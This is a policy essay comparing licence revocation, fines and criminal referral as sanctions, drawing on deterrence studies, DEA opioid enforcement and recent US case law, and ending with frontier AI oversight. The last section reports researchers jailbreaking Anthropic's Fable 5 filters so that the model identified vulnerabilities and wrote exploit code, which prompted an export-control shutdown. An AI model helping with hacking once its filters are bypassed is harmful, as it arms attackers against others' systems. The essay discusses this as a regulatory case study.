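Fines are harder to assess because many drivers do not bear the full penalty. *Court Procedures for Handling Intoxicated Drivers* reports that US courts often waive fines so that offenders can afford treatment, or let them pay over a long period.

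Findings about drivers are an imperfect guide to companies. A breath test gives the police evidence within minutes, while the DEA may need years of shipping records to build a case against a wholesaler. Few drivers can hire lawyers to get a licence back within a day, as Cardinal Health's lawyers did. Suspending a driver also does little harm to anyone else, so the threat is easy to believe. Drunk drivers lose their own licences, whereas a manager who breaks the rules puts the company's licence at risk.

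Companies could be easier to deter than drunk drivers, who probably don't weigh the risks carefully when deciding whether to drive. Braithwaite and Geis argued that corporate crimes are calculated risks rather than crimes of passion, so corporate offenders should respond more to penalties.

### Reviews of research on corporate crime

In *What Works?*, Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016) combined 80 estimates from 58 studies to test whether corporate offenders respond to legal and regulatory interventions. They sorted the interventions into laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policy (which includes inspections) and combinations of these. Among the single measures, only regulatory policy significantly reduced offending by companies, and this result did not hold for every type of study. Combinations reduced offending more consistently.

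Schell-Busey and colleagues compare this finding to responsive regulation, and it gives the enforcement pyramid some support. But a study of combined measures cannot show which measures mattered. An agency that inspects, fines and prosecutes may be making more effort overall than one that only inspects. The review also groups punitive sanctions together, so it cannot rank licence loss against prison or fines.

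The quality of the evidence is also in doubt. 3ie, which assesses research reviews, gives the 2016 review by Schell-Busey and colleagues a low confidence rating. It gives a high rating to *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), an earlier review by much the same team. Laufer, who doubts the evidence for corporate deterrence, co-wrote the earlier review. Braithwaite is more positive in *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016). He thinks scholars will be surprised by how many useful studies the 2016 review found, although he accepts that the studies have limits for most of the review's tests.

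### What managers fear and what they do

The criminologist Sally Simpson, who worked on both reviews, has also run experiments with business students and managers. Participants read about a manager who could break the law, with details varied at random, and say how likely they would be to break it themselves. In *Sanction Threats and Appeals to Morality* (1996), Paternoster and Simpson found that the threat of sanctions mattered mainly to people with weak moral objections to the offence and made almost no difference to people with strong ones. Legal sanctions had a strong influence in a later experiment on environmental offences. But participants could not gain a bonus or go to prison for their answers, so they may behave differently at work.

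In *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, Braithwaite and Makkai looked at real compliance instead. Between 1988 and 1990 they interviewed the chief executives of 410 Australian nursing homes, soon after government inspectors had rated each home against 31 standards of care. The homes were small, with about 40 employees on average, and most chief executives had direct control over their staff, so the threat of sanctions should work there if it works on any company.

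The chief executives rated how bad five sanctions would be for a home like theirs. On the scale, losing federal funding for new residents equals 1.

| Sanction | Median rating |
|---|---|
| Prosecution and a A$2,000 fine | 0.5 |
| No federal funding for new residents | 1 |
| No annual increase in federal funding | 2 |
| Loss of all federal funding | 5 |
| Loss of licence | 8 |

The executives considered losing the licence 16 times as bad as prosecution with a fine, which supports the view that firms fear licence loss most. Braithwaite and Makkai also multiplied each executive's estimates of the chance of detection, the chance of the sanction and its severity, much as in the formula *p* × *S*. But the result had no significant relationship with compliance for any of the five sanctions.

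The results were much the same when the researchers replaced the fine with a prison sentence for the home's owner. Even among the 64 chief executives who owned all or part of their home, those who most feared a year in jail did not comply more than the others.

The researchers tested the theory separately on profit-making homes, on executives who had thought about sanctions and on less emotional executives. They also allowed for the cost of meeting each standard. None of this made the theory fit much better. The only belief that predicted compliance was the perceived chance that the state government would detect violations. That link was weak, with a correlation of about 0.1, and it lost significance when they included all the sanctions at once.

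These results do not prove that sanctions are useless. Some executives admitted guessing the probabilities, and random guesses make a real relationship look weaker. The study also compares people's beliefs about sanctions, not places with different sanctions, so it would miss the effect if fear of losing a licence improved care by the same amount in every home. The A$2,000 fine was also very small. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *Patrick Schumacher on the Role Of Civil Monetary Penalties*, Schumacher suggests that fines on US nursing homes may not deter if they are below half a percent of annual patient revenue. For a home with 40 employees, A$2,000 would almost certainly have been below that level.

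Makkai and Braithwaite (1994) tested the theory again in *Dialectics of Corporate Deterrence*, using data that followed homes over time. *Procedural Justice* (1996) reports that the theory still had no general explanatory power, and examines a rival explanation, that managers comply more when they think the regulator treats them fairly.

Research on OSHA's workplace inspections also suggests that the size of a penalty matters less than the formula implies. Scholz reports that workplaces become safer after an inspection that leads to a penalty, but that a larger penalty makes little difference within the normal range. He attributes this to the penalty drawing busy managers' attention to a danger they had overlooked. Thornton and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their survey about news of fines. Scholz also found that OSHA offices reduced injuries more when they cooperated with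 firms and punished them less often but more heavily, in line with the enforcement pyramid.

### Closing opioid suppliers

The best measurements of the effects of licence loss come from the DEA's actions against opioid suppliers. Economists can follow these effects closely because wholesalers must report their opioid shipments. Soliman (2025), in *Disrupting drug markets*, studied about 200 actions against doctors and 45 against pharmacies between 2006 and 2014. In each case the DEA had issued an order to show cause after an audit. He compared how opioid sales and deaths changed in counties with and without such an action.

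The table shows the estimated changes after an action against one doctor, adjusted for lasting differences between counties and for national trends. Deaths are per 100,000 residents a year.

| | Average | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Opioids dispensed per resident (milligrams, as morphine) | 396 | −37 |
| All drug overdose deaths | 13.0 | −1.0 |
| Heroin deaths | 0.64 | +0.36 |
| Deaths from other opioids | 11.4 | −0.9 |

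Action against a single doctor cut opioid dispensing in the doctor's county by about 10 percent, with no offsetting rise in neighbouring areas. One reason is that roughly 1 percent of opioid prescribers accounted for nearly half of all doses, so few other doctors were willing to take over the customers.

Some users switched to heroin, and heroin deaths rose by more than half. In a 2025 interview with the American Economic Association, *Targeted supply-side enforcement in the controlled substance market*, Soliman said there were two fewer deaths from prescription opioids for each extra heroin death. He puts the average net benefit of an action at almost $30 million per county. The fall in total overdose deaths is less certain than the fall in dispensing because it narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance in these estimates.

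Actions against pharmacies did less good. Dispensing in the county fell by about as much, but sales in nearby areas rose and offset the drop. Within a year, the average sanctioned pharmacy dispensed 77 percent less, while the average pharmacy with newly suspicious sales dispensed 110 percent more. Heroin deaths rose, and total overdose deaths did not clearly change. Former DEA officials told Soliman that corrupt doctors tend to work alone while corrupt pharmacies belong to larger criminal networks, but he could not test this.

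Donahoe, in *Supplier Enforcement and the Opioid Crisis*, studied the same period but counted 540 suppliers that the authorities had shut down by suspending a licence or arresting someone. To measure displacement, he compared what a closed supplier had sold with the fall in the county's total supply. If a pharmacy had sold 100 pills and the county's supply fell by 60, the pass-through rate was 60 percent, and customers had replaced the other 40 pills elsewhere.

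| Suppliers shut down | Number | Fall in US supply (million doses) | Share passed through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors and other prescribers | 401 | 600 | Not measured |
| Pharmacies | 125 | 102 | 146% |
| Wholesalers' distribution centres | 14 | 271 | 38% |

Closing a distribution centre reduced supply more than ten times as much as closing a doctor's practice, even though other wholesalers replaced most of the lost shipments. They mainly replaced shipments to ordinary pharmacies, so the closures did little harm to the legitimate market. Among the tenth of pharmacies that looked most likely to sell to drug users, 95 percent of the lost supply was not replaced.

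The 146 percent figure for pharmacies suggests general deterrence, because it means other pharmacies in the county also cut their sales. But the true figure could plausibly be from 93 to 198 percent, so this effect may not exist. Soliman offers weak evidence that doctors react similarly. In three cities where the DEA acted against a doctor in 2013, other doctors' opioid prescriptions to older and disabled patients on Medicare fell sharply.

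Donahoe estimates that the closures prevented 5,948 overdose deaths, about 11 per closure, and finds no increase in heroin deaths. Soliman does find an increase, about half as large as the fall in prescription opioid deaths. Both could be right, because Donahoe's main estimate rules out only an increase more than 54 percent as large as the fall. A separate analysis of the 100 largest losses of supply is harder to reconcile with Soliman, because it rules out any increase above 8 percent of the fall. But all of those losses came from closing distribution centres, and a pharmacy's customers may react differently from patients who lose their doctor.

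The two studies also disagree about displacement between pharmacies. Soliman found it, but Donahoe found little, even when he looked at whole commuting areas instead of counties. Donahoe's sample is larger and includes arrests, which might frighten other pharmacists more than a proposed revocation does. But he could not adjust the commuting-area estimates for changes in state policy, so Soliman may still be right.

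Other recent work also finds that customers move. Burton and Churchill (2025), in *Supply-Side Opioid Restrictions and the Retail Pharmacy Market*, found that more standalone pharmacies closed in states with laws against pill mills, while sales rose at pharmacies just across the border in states without such laws. Balestra, Liebert and colleagues (2021), in *Behavioral Responses to Supply-Side Drug Policy During the Opioid Epidemic*, found that when states began monitoring prescriptions, long-term users went to prescribers in other states or turned to heroin. *Anatomy of Opioid Diversion* (2025) adds that patients with a medical need may lose access if few other pharmacies are nearby.

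Licence loss can therefore prevent a lot of harm when a few suppliers cause most of it and others will not replace them. Most of the measured benefit comes from ending the closed suppliers' own sales (incapacitation), which is easier to observe than deterrence. The 540 closures reduced national supply by only 4 percent in nine years, so any deterrent effect on the remaining suppliers was too weak to prevent the epidemic.

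### The comparison nobody has made

No study has compared firms that face licence loss with similar firms elsewhere that face prison. The pollution studies measured inspections and fines but included almost no revocations to compare them with, and Davis-Besse's losses show only how much a shutdown can cost.

Regulators make the comparison difficult by using several sanctions at once. Donahoe describes Mingo County, West Virginia, which had fewer than 27,000 residents but received more than 43 million opioid pills between 2006 and 2014. In 2009 the DEA raided a nearby clinic and a pharmacy in the county, and both closed. Two of the clinic's doctors went to prison for a year. The pharmacy owner's second shop stayed open, but its opioid shipments also fell sharply. After another raid in early 2010, two more doctors went to prison for six months. Total shipments to the county fell by 73 percent.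 Shipments to the second shop may have fallen because its owner feared closure, prison or another raid, or just because he had lost the doctors whose prescriptions he filled.

Donahoe also found that suppliers typically cut their opioid sales sharply after the first enforcement step they would have noticed, usually a search warrant. Many did not lose their licence or face arrest until much later. Detection alone may have changed their behaviour, whichever penalty they expected.

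Comparing offenders who received different penalties would not isolate the effects of those penalties, because prosecutors tend to choose the worst cases. A firm that reoffends after a conviction might also have reoffended after a suspension. Researchers need differences in the law that do not depend on how badly each firm has behaved.

Breaking the 31 standards for Australian nursing homes was a crime in New South Wales but not in the other states. Homes in New South Wales complied much better than those in South Australia, which had no state enforcement, but so did homes in Queensland, where breaking the standards was not a crime. Braithwaite and Makkai had checked the reliability of inspectors' ratings only within New South Wales and Victoria, so some of the gap could reflect stricter inspectors in South Australia.

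Doctors would be easier to study than companies, because there are many of them and some lose their licences without going to prison. *The Opioid Doctors* (Gershowitz, 2020) examines whether losing a licence is a sufficient penalty for doctors who deal drugs. If one state made suspension faster while a similar state prosecuted more doctors, researchers could compare opioid prescribing by the unpunished doctors in each. But a doctor personally faces both licence loss and prison, unlike a company manager, so even a clear result might not apply to large companies.

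## What courts and statutes allow at each step

Delay makes any sanction weaker. Suppose a licence earns a firm $10 million in profit at the end of each year, and the firm discounts future money at 10 percent a year. Losing the licence today would cost the firm $100 million, but losing it in five years would cost only $62 million in today's money. US law slows each sanction in a different way, and two Supreme Court decisions since 2024 have changed how quickly agencies can collect fines.

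### Notice before withdrawing a licence

Section 558(c) of the Administrative Procedure Act requires federal agencies to give a licensee notice and a chance to comply. Under the text in the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, the notice must set out the facts or conduct that might justify suspending or revoking the licence, and the licensee must have a chance to "demonstrate or achieve compliance with all lawful requirements" before the agency starts proceedings.

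This makes part of the enforcement pyramid compulsory. If an agency moved straight to revocation over an honest mistake, a court could set the revocation aside. The second chance can be short, though. ATF's rule *Opportunity for compliance* gives businesses with explosives licences 15 days to respond.

An agency can skip these steps if the licensee acted wilfully, or if "public health, interest, or safety requires otherwise". A federal agency would have to give the plating shop notice and time to repair a pump that failed overnight, but it could start revocation proceedings at once if the manager knowingly ran the line without the pump. Some appeals courts treat careless disregard of the rules as wilful here, so an agency may not have to prove that anyone meant to break the law. The safety exception fits cases like Peach Bottom, where operators were sleeping on duty and the NRC could not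 reasonably have given them time to correct the problem.

"Public interest" could cover almost anything, so an agency might be tempted to rely on it routinely. Under the explosives rule, officials must state in the notice that they are using an exception, so the licensee at least knows what to challenge.

If a firm applies for renewal on time, section 558(c) keeps its licence for a continuing activity in force until the agency makes a final decision, so the agency cannot end the licence sooner by letting it expire.

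### Hearings, emergency suspension and stays

The exceptions let the agency skip the warning, but the firm keeps any right to a hearing that the licensing law grants. In a formal hearing, the agency must show that its allegations are more likely true than not. Each side can object to the judge's recommended decision, and the agency must rule on every objection and give reasons. If the firm appeals, the court decides whether substantial evidence supports the decision but does not retry the facts.

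These steps can be quick. The DEA says that in the Morris & Dickson case, the company filed its objections, the government replied, and the record reached the Administrator within three months of the judge's recommendation. Most of the delay came after that, and section 558(c) sets no deadline for a final decision on revocation.

An agency needs a specific power to suspend a licence before the hearing, because the exceptions in section 558(c) do not create one. The firm can then ask a court for a stay or a restraining order to block the suspension while the case continues. The judge usually considers whether the firm is likely to win, whether it would suffer irreparable harm, and what the public interest requires.

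A firm that loses all its sales can usually show irreparable harm, because it generally cannot recover the lost profits from the government even if it wins. The immediate loss of income that firms fear from a suspension therefore also makes the suspension easier to block, as the DEA found with both Cardinal Health and Morris & Dickson.

### Fines and the right to a jury

The Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in "Suits at common law", broadly the kinds of lawsuit that English courts heard with juries in the 18th century. Between 2007 and 2010 George Jarkesy set up two investment funds that raised about $24 million. The SEC accused him and his firm of lying about the funds' strategy and auditor, and of inflating their value to collect higher fees. Congress had recently let the SEC impose fines in such cases through its own hearings, so the SEC used one instead of going to court.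 An SEC judge ruled in 2014, and in 2020 the agency ordered a $300,000 penalty and banned Jarkesy from the securities industry.

In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a defendant whom the SEC had fined for securities fraud had a right to a jury trial. The Court first considered whether the SEC's claim was the type that required a jury, and relied mainly on the purpose of the payment. Making someone return money may only restore the earlier position, but a payment meant to punish or deter is a legal penalty. The SEC's fines were penalties because the factors for setting them included past violations and the need for deterrence. On this reasoning, any fine that a regulator uses to deter may entitle the defendant to a jury.

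The Court then considered an exception for "public rights", a loosely defined group of matters that Congress can leave to agencies. It found that the exception did not apply because the SEC's claims closely resembled common-law fraud suits. But it did not overrule *Atlas Roofing*, a 1977 decision that allowed an agency to impose fines itself for breaches of workplace-safety rules. Those rules resembled a detailed building code and had no counterpart in the common law.

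Appeals courts have since disagreed about how to apply the exception. The table lists six of their rulings, as described in the Congressional Research Service's *Two Years After SEC v. Jarkesy* (2026).

| Appeals court | Agency and subject of the fine | Can the agency impose it in-house? |
|---|---|---|
| Third Circuit | Aviation regulator: hazardous cargo | Yes |
| Fourth Circuit | Health department: nursing-home standards | Yes |
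| Fifth Circuit | Bank regulator: unsafe banking | Yes |
| Seventh Circuit | Deposit insurer: unsafe banking | Yes |
| Third Circuit | Labor Department: breach of farm workers' job terms | No |
| Fifth Circuit | Health department: unauthorised vapes | No |

The Third and Fourth Circuits compared the agency's claim with old lawsuits. Rules on packing flammable paint for a flight had no equivalent among them, but failing to give workers the housing promised in their contract looked like an ordinary breach of contract. The Fifth Circuit also asked whether the government had historically decided such cases without courts. It compared selling unauthorised vapes to selling bad food or wine, for which people could sue centuries ago. The Fifth Circuit's test is harder for a regulator of a new product to pass.

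Most NRC and EPA fines would probably survive the first test, since a limit on zinc in water or radiation from a package is much like a building code. Fines for lying to the regulator, as at Davis-Besse, look more like fraud and are more vulnerable. The DEA would lose little, because it already needs prosecutors to obtain fines. Agencies that can fine only through their own hearings, such as the Department of Agriculture, are at greatest risk, because if they lose that power, they cannot take their cases to court unless Congress changes the law.

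The Supreme Court is now reviewing the farm case, in which the Labor Department fined Sun Valley Orchards in New Jersey about half a million dollars over unsafe drinking water, crowded housing and unpaid wages. At the hearing in November 2026, the government's lawyer called a rule that civil penalties always belong in court "the nuclear option" and predicted that many violations would go unpunished. The justices seemed divided, according to NPR's *Supreme Court seems split over federal agencies' ability to fine for law violations* (2026). The Court also agreed to consider whether the visa law authorises these proceedings at all, according to its order granting review in *Department of Labor v. Sun Valley Orchards, LLC* (2026). If the justices decide that it does not, they could leave the constitutional question open.

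### Fines that firms can refuse to pay

In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) fined four phone companies a total of about $196 million for failing to protect customers' location data. In one case, a Missouri sheriff had obtained location data by uploading irrelevant documents in place of a warrant. The companies paid and then challenged the fines in court. The Fifth Circuit cancelled AT&T's $57 million fine because the company had not received a jury trial, while the Second Circuit and the D.C. Circuit upheld the fines on the other three.

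The Supreme Court resolved the conflict in the FCC's favour, by eight votes to one, in *Federal Communications Commission v. AT&T, Inc* (2026). It reasoned that an FCC fine does not take away the right to a jury because nobody has to pay it. A company that ignores the order owes no interest, and the FCC cannot hold the unpaid fine against it. The Justice Department may sue within five years of the order, but it must then prove the whole case to a jury as if the FCC had made no findings. The SEC, by contrast, could collect Jarkesy's fine by taking money from his wages.

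The FCC kept its procedure, but its fines became a weaker threat. If a company expects the Justice Department to sue to collect half of all unpaid fines and win four-fifths of those cases, a $57 million fine has an expected cost of about $23 million, even after the FCC has found a violation. Legal fees and bad publicity may still persuade some companies to pay. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) suggests that more companies may refuse to pay. It also cites a brief that counted at least eleven other federal statutes with similar procedures.

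Congress could reduce this dependence on the Justice Department by letting agencies bring their own lawsuits. It could also let each firm choose between an agency hearing and a court case. Many might choose the hearing, which is usually cheaper and faster.

### Licences and the right to a jury

Courts have so far given agencies more freedom to revoke licences than to impose fines. In January 2026 a federal judge in Washington refused to stop SEC proceedings that could ban two investment advisers for life. He held that *Jarkesy* covers civil penalties and leaves the agency free to impose industry bans itself, according to DLA Piper's *SEC industry bars post-Jarkesy* (2026). Past practice also supports the agencies' position, because they were withdrawing licences long before in-house fines became common.

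However, the ruling is weak support for revoking a company's licence. It came from a single trial judge, and the two advisers had already settled an SEC lawsuit in court. The Fifth Circuit has also extended *Jarkesy* to orders that involve no fine. In March 2026 it held that the Federal Trade Commission could not use its own hearing to impose a 20-year ban on the software company Intuit advertising products as free, because deceptive advertising resembled claims that courts used to hear.

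A firm that lost its licence for deceiving a regulator might make the same argument. The agency could answer that Intuit needed no permission to advertise, whereas a licensee operates only because the government allows it to. If courts accept that answer, an agency can close a business by revoking its licence without a jury trial, but may need one to collect a $300,000 fine.

### Criminal referral

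Criminal cases need much stronger evidence. Suppose the evidence makes it 70 percent likely that the plating shop's manager knew the pump was broken. That is enough for a civil penalty or revocation, but a jury should acquit him of a knowing violation.

Some crimes also require wilfulness. A knowing violation requires only awareness of the facts, but a wilful one usually requires knowing that the conduct is unlawful, though not which rule it breaks. For example, prosecutors can charge people who "knowingly and willfully" break the federal energy regulator's rules, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner. An executive who ran a plant without reading the rules might escape such a charge, but the agency could still revoke the plant's licence.

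The White House's *Executive Order 14294* (May 2025) pushes agencies towards this stricter standard even where the law does not require it. It says prosecutions for breaking regulations should focus on people who allegedly knew that their conduct was unlawful. It also required agencies to publish a list of the regulations that carry criminal penalties, and it strongly discourages enforcing any that are not on the list. The order exempts national-security rules, and defendants cannot rely on it in court.

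Agencies also had to explain how they would decide which cases to refer. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Guidance on Referrals for Potential Criminal Enforcement* (2025) tells staff to consider four factors, among others:

- the harm or risk of harm
- what the suspect could have gained
- whether the suspect had specialised knowledge or a licence in the industry
- any evidence that the suspect knew the conduct was unlawful or knew the regulation

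The third factor favours referral in most nuclear cases, because the NRC mainly deals with licensed firms and trained staff. The fourth will probably distinguish cases better. At Davis-Besse, the risk and the possible gain were large, and the evidence of knowledge was strong. The order might not have applied there, because it covers breaches of regulations, whereas lying to a federal agency is a statutory crime. The case for referral is much weaker for someone like John Park, who had left the warehouse's sanitation to subordinates.

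The Department of Justice (2026) uses the same four factors to decide whether to prosecute, so a case that looks weak on them can also fail at this step.

### Civil and criminal cases at the same time

The Supreme Court has accepted that civil and criminal cases can overlap. In *United States v. Kordel* (1970), it upheld two executives' convictions for misbranding drugs, although prosecutors may have benefited from answers that one of them gave in a civil case. Courts may object if the government brings a civil case solely to gather evidence for a prosecution.

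Parallel civil and criminal cases can slow each other down. An executive who fears prosecution can refuse to answer civil investigators' questions, though a company has no such right. Grand-jury secrecy usually stops prosecutors from sharing testimony with the agency. A judge may also pause a civil lawsuit until the criminal case ends. Regulators therefore have reason to collect records and deal with any immediate danger before making a referral.

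### The easiest and slowest steps

Apart from a warning letter, a consent order is legally the easiest step, because the firm agrees to it and gives up its right to contest it. If the firm refuses, an emergency suspension is the fastest sanction, provided the agency has the power to impose one and no court blocks it. Ordinary revocation takes longer but needs neither a jury nor a prosecutor.

Prosecution is the hardest case to win, but a contested fine can take longer. News reports exposed the phone companies' practices in 2018, and the FCC proposed fines in 2020 and issued its orders in 2024. If the companies had refused to pay, the Justice Department could have waited until 2029 to sue, and the trial would have come after that.

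Fines for technical violations can come much faster if an agency can still impose them in-house. The NRC fined Holtec in the same year as its faulty shipment.

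## What governments can already do to a frontier AI developer

The rules on notice and hearings protect firms that hold a licence. No US law in force requires a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, to hold one. Three states have passed laws that require large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents or face fines. The European Union can go further and take a model off its market. The US government has no such statute, but in June 2026 it used export controls to shut down two models within hours.

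The table lists these powers as of December 2026, along with two of the bills in Congress.

| Law or bill | Status | Maximum penalty | Specific power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | $1 million per violation | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Enacted, starts January 2027 | $3 million for a repeat violation | None |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Enacted, starts January 2027 | $3 million for a repeat violation | None |
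| EU AI Act | In force | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| US export controls | In force, but lawyers dispute their use on AI models | 20 years in prison for a wilful breach | Licence requirement for foreign access |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Bill | $1 million a day, or $10 million a day for breaching an emergency order | Emergency orders of 45 and 90 days |
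| House "kill switch" bill | Bill | $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for ignoring a shutdown order | Shutdown order |

### State fines

The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois all cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and put most of their duties on the largest developers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A large developer must publish a plan that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks, protects its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and decides whether to release a model. It must also publish a report with each new frontier model. California gives developers 15 days to report a serious safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours.

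New York opened registration in November 2026 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must sign up by 1 January, according to AI Policy Daily's *Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO* (2026). Registration identifies who owns and runs each developer, but it is not a licence, because the state does not use it to decide who may train a model. Illinois will also require a yearly independent audit from 2028, making it the first state to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

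The fines are small for companies of this size. A repeat violation in New York can cost $3 million, which is about two days' revenue for the smallest developer that has to register and far less for the largest. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the New York and Illinois laws do not clearly limit a continuing violation to one fine a day, so the total could be higher. Small fines can also work better than their size suggests, as they did with the paper mills. But most of the duties concern documents and reports, so a developer could meet all of them and still release a dangerous model.

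Valerie Braithwaite complained that tax authorities run enforcement pyramids without tops, and the same is true of governments overseeing frontier AI developers. Some states want stronger powers. In November, California officials proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside the labs, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Florida has tried to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

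### The European ladder

The EU AI Act comes closest to a full enforcement pyramid for frontier developers. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the US threshold. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can demand documents from the developer and test the model itself. It can open talks with the developer and make binding any safety commitments the developer offers, much like a consent order. It can also ask the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

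A developer that refuses any of this faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is up to €600 million. The version of the Act that the EU adopted in 2024 imposed duties on general-purpose models from August 2025 and let the Commission fine their developers from August 2026.

The recall power is weaker than revocation. The Commission enforces it with a fine, so a company could in principle pay and keep offering the model. It also covers only the European market, so an American developer that withdrew a model there could still sell it elsewhere and use it to build the next one.

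### The June 2026 export-licence case

Anthropic, the San Francisco company behind the Claude models, released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both are the same underlying model. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations for use in defending computer systems. Fable was for the general public, so Anthropic added filters to block requests for help with hacking.

Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's filters. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of this. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get an export licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The rule covered foreign nationals living in the United States,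 including those on Anthropic's staff.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern. It had heard only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak.

Commerce had used an **"is-informed" letter**, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Such letters take effect at once, without public consultation, and the department had used them before to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Commerce created the need for a licence and withheld the licence in the same letter, which had much the same effect as the DEA immediately suspending a pharmacy's existing permission. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts such decisions from the notice and second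 chance in section 558(c), and from the usual route to court review.

### The stated grounds and the warning

Commerce gave two legal grounds for the controls, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was its power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a rule against exports at risk of reaching the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Anthropic could not learn from either ground what was wrong with Fable's safeguards or how to fix them.

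Accounts differ on whether Anthropic was warned. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and Anthropic had refused. He said the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" usable. Anthropic said the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. Rozenshtein (2026) sets out both accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* and calls the facts murky.

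Anthropic later tested the claim and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If so, shutting down Fable took little away from attackers. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but Commerce published no assessment that outsiders could compare with it.

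Four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to Commerce on 18 June to ask when officials had first raised the problem with Anthropic, whether the company had a chance to fix it, and what it would have to do to get the controls lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They also asked whether Commerce had carried out the interagency review and public notice that they understood the law to require for new controls on emerging technology.

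The Commerce Department had not held an interagency review of the is-informed letter. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that such a letter did not need one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but they did not have to approve this letter. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". He would not confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised the problem with the White House.

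### How the controls ended

Commerce lifted the controls in two stages. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic to give Mythos to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, but Fable stayed offline. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had made "significant progress". He kept the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*.

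On 30 June, after 18 days, Commerce lifted the controls on both models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists three conditions: Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick said he could reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

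By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also blocked more harmless coding requests. The company promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, quicker warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. The deal resembled the NRC's settlement with Curium, but it involved no formal order. In public, Lutnick said only that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). Another developer could not use that statement as a standard for its own models.

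### Whether using a model counts as an export

The legal dispute was over whether it counts as an export when someone abroad types a question into an AI model and gets a reply, while the model weights stay on the developer's servers. The Commerce Department had for years said that remote use of software was not an export, and three of its advisory opinions to that effect, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, were still on its website. In January 2026 the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power.

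Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds an argument based on the rules for showing controlled technology to foreigners inside the United States. This counts as an export only if it "releases" the technology, and the Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access was not a release. Users of Fable never see its weights or code. The rules also exclude compiled software, although a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it.

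Commerce could answer that access might eventually give away part of the technology, because a rival can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the replies, a practice called distillation. Rozenshtein suggests that some individual replies could count as controlled technology if they contained information needed for a cyberattack. But the letter covered the models as a whole, not individual replies. The military-intelligence rule also applies to named countries, so it is a strange basis for a ban that covered Canadian civilians.

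Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No court settled the question, so Commerce can still threaten to use the same power. A short suspension is hard to challenge because it may end before a judge can rule.

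### Two readings of the case

Supporters of licensing can point to how fast Anthropic moved. It complied within hours, although it thought the order was a mistake. Within 18 days it had a new filter and had made promises about future models. According to Sacks, it had refused to fix the same problem when officials asked. If he is right, Anthropic, like Peach Bottom's owner, changed course only when every day of shutdown cost it money.

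Other developers may have responded too. While the controls on Anthropic were still partly in place, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model to approved partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process was not quite "optimal". Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route. Commerce therefore resembles what Ayres and Braithwaite call a benign big gun, a regulator that can rely mostly on persuasion because it has severe sanctions available.

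The case is weaker evidence that losing a licence deters more than prison does, because a wilful breach of export controls is a crime and Anthropic's executives would have risked prison by keeping the models online. Fast compliance is also a poor measure of how much safer anyone became. The new filter addressed one technique, and if Anthropic's tests are right, an attacker could have got the same help from an older model.

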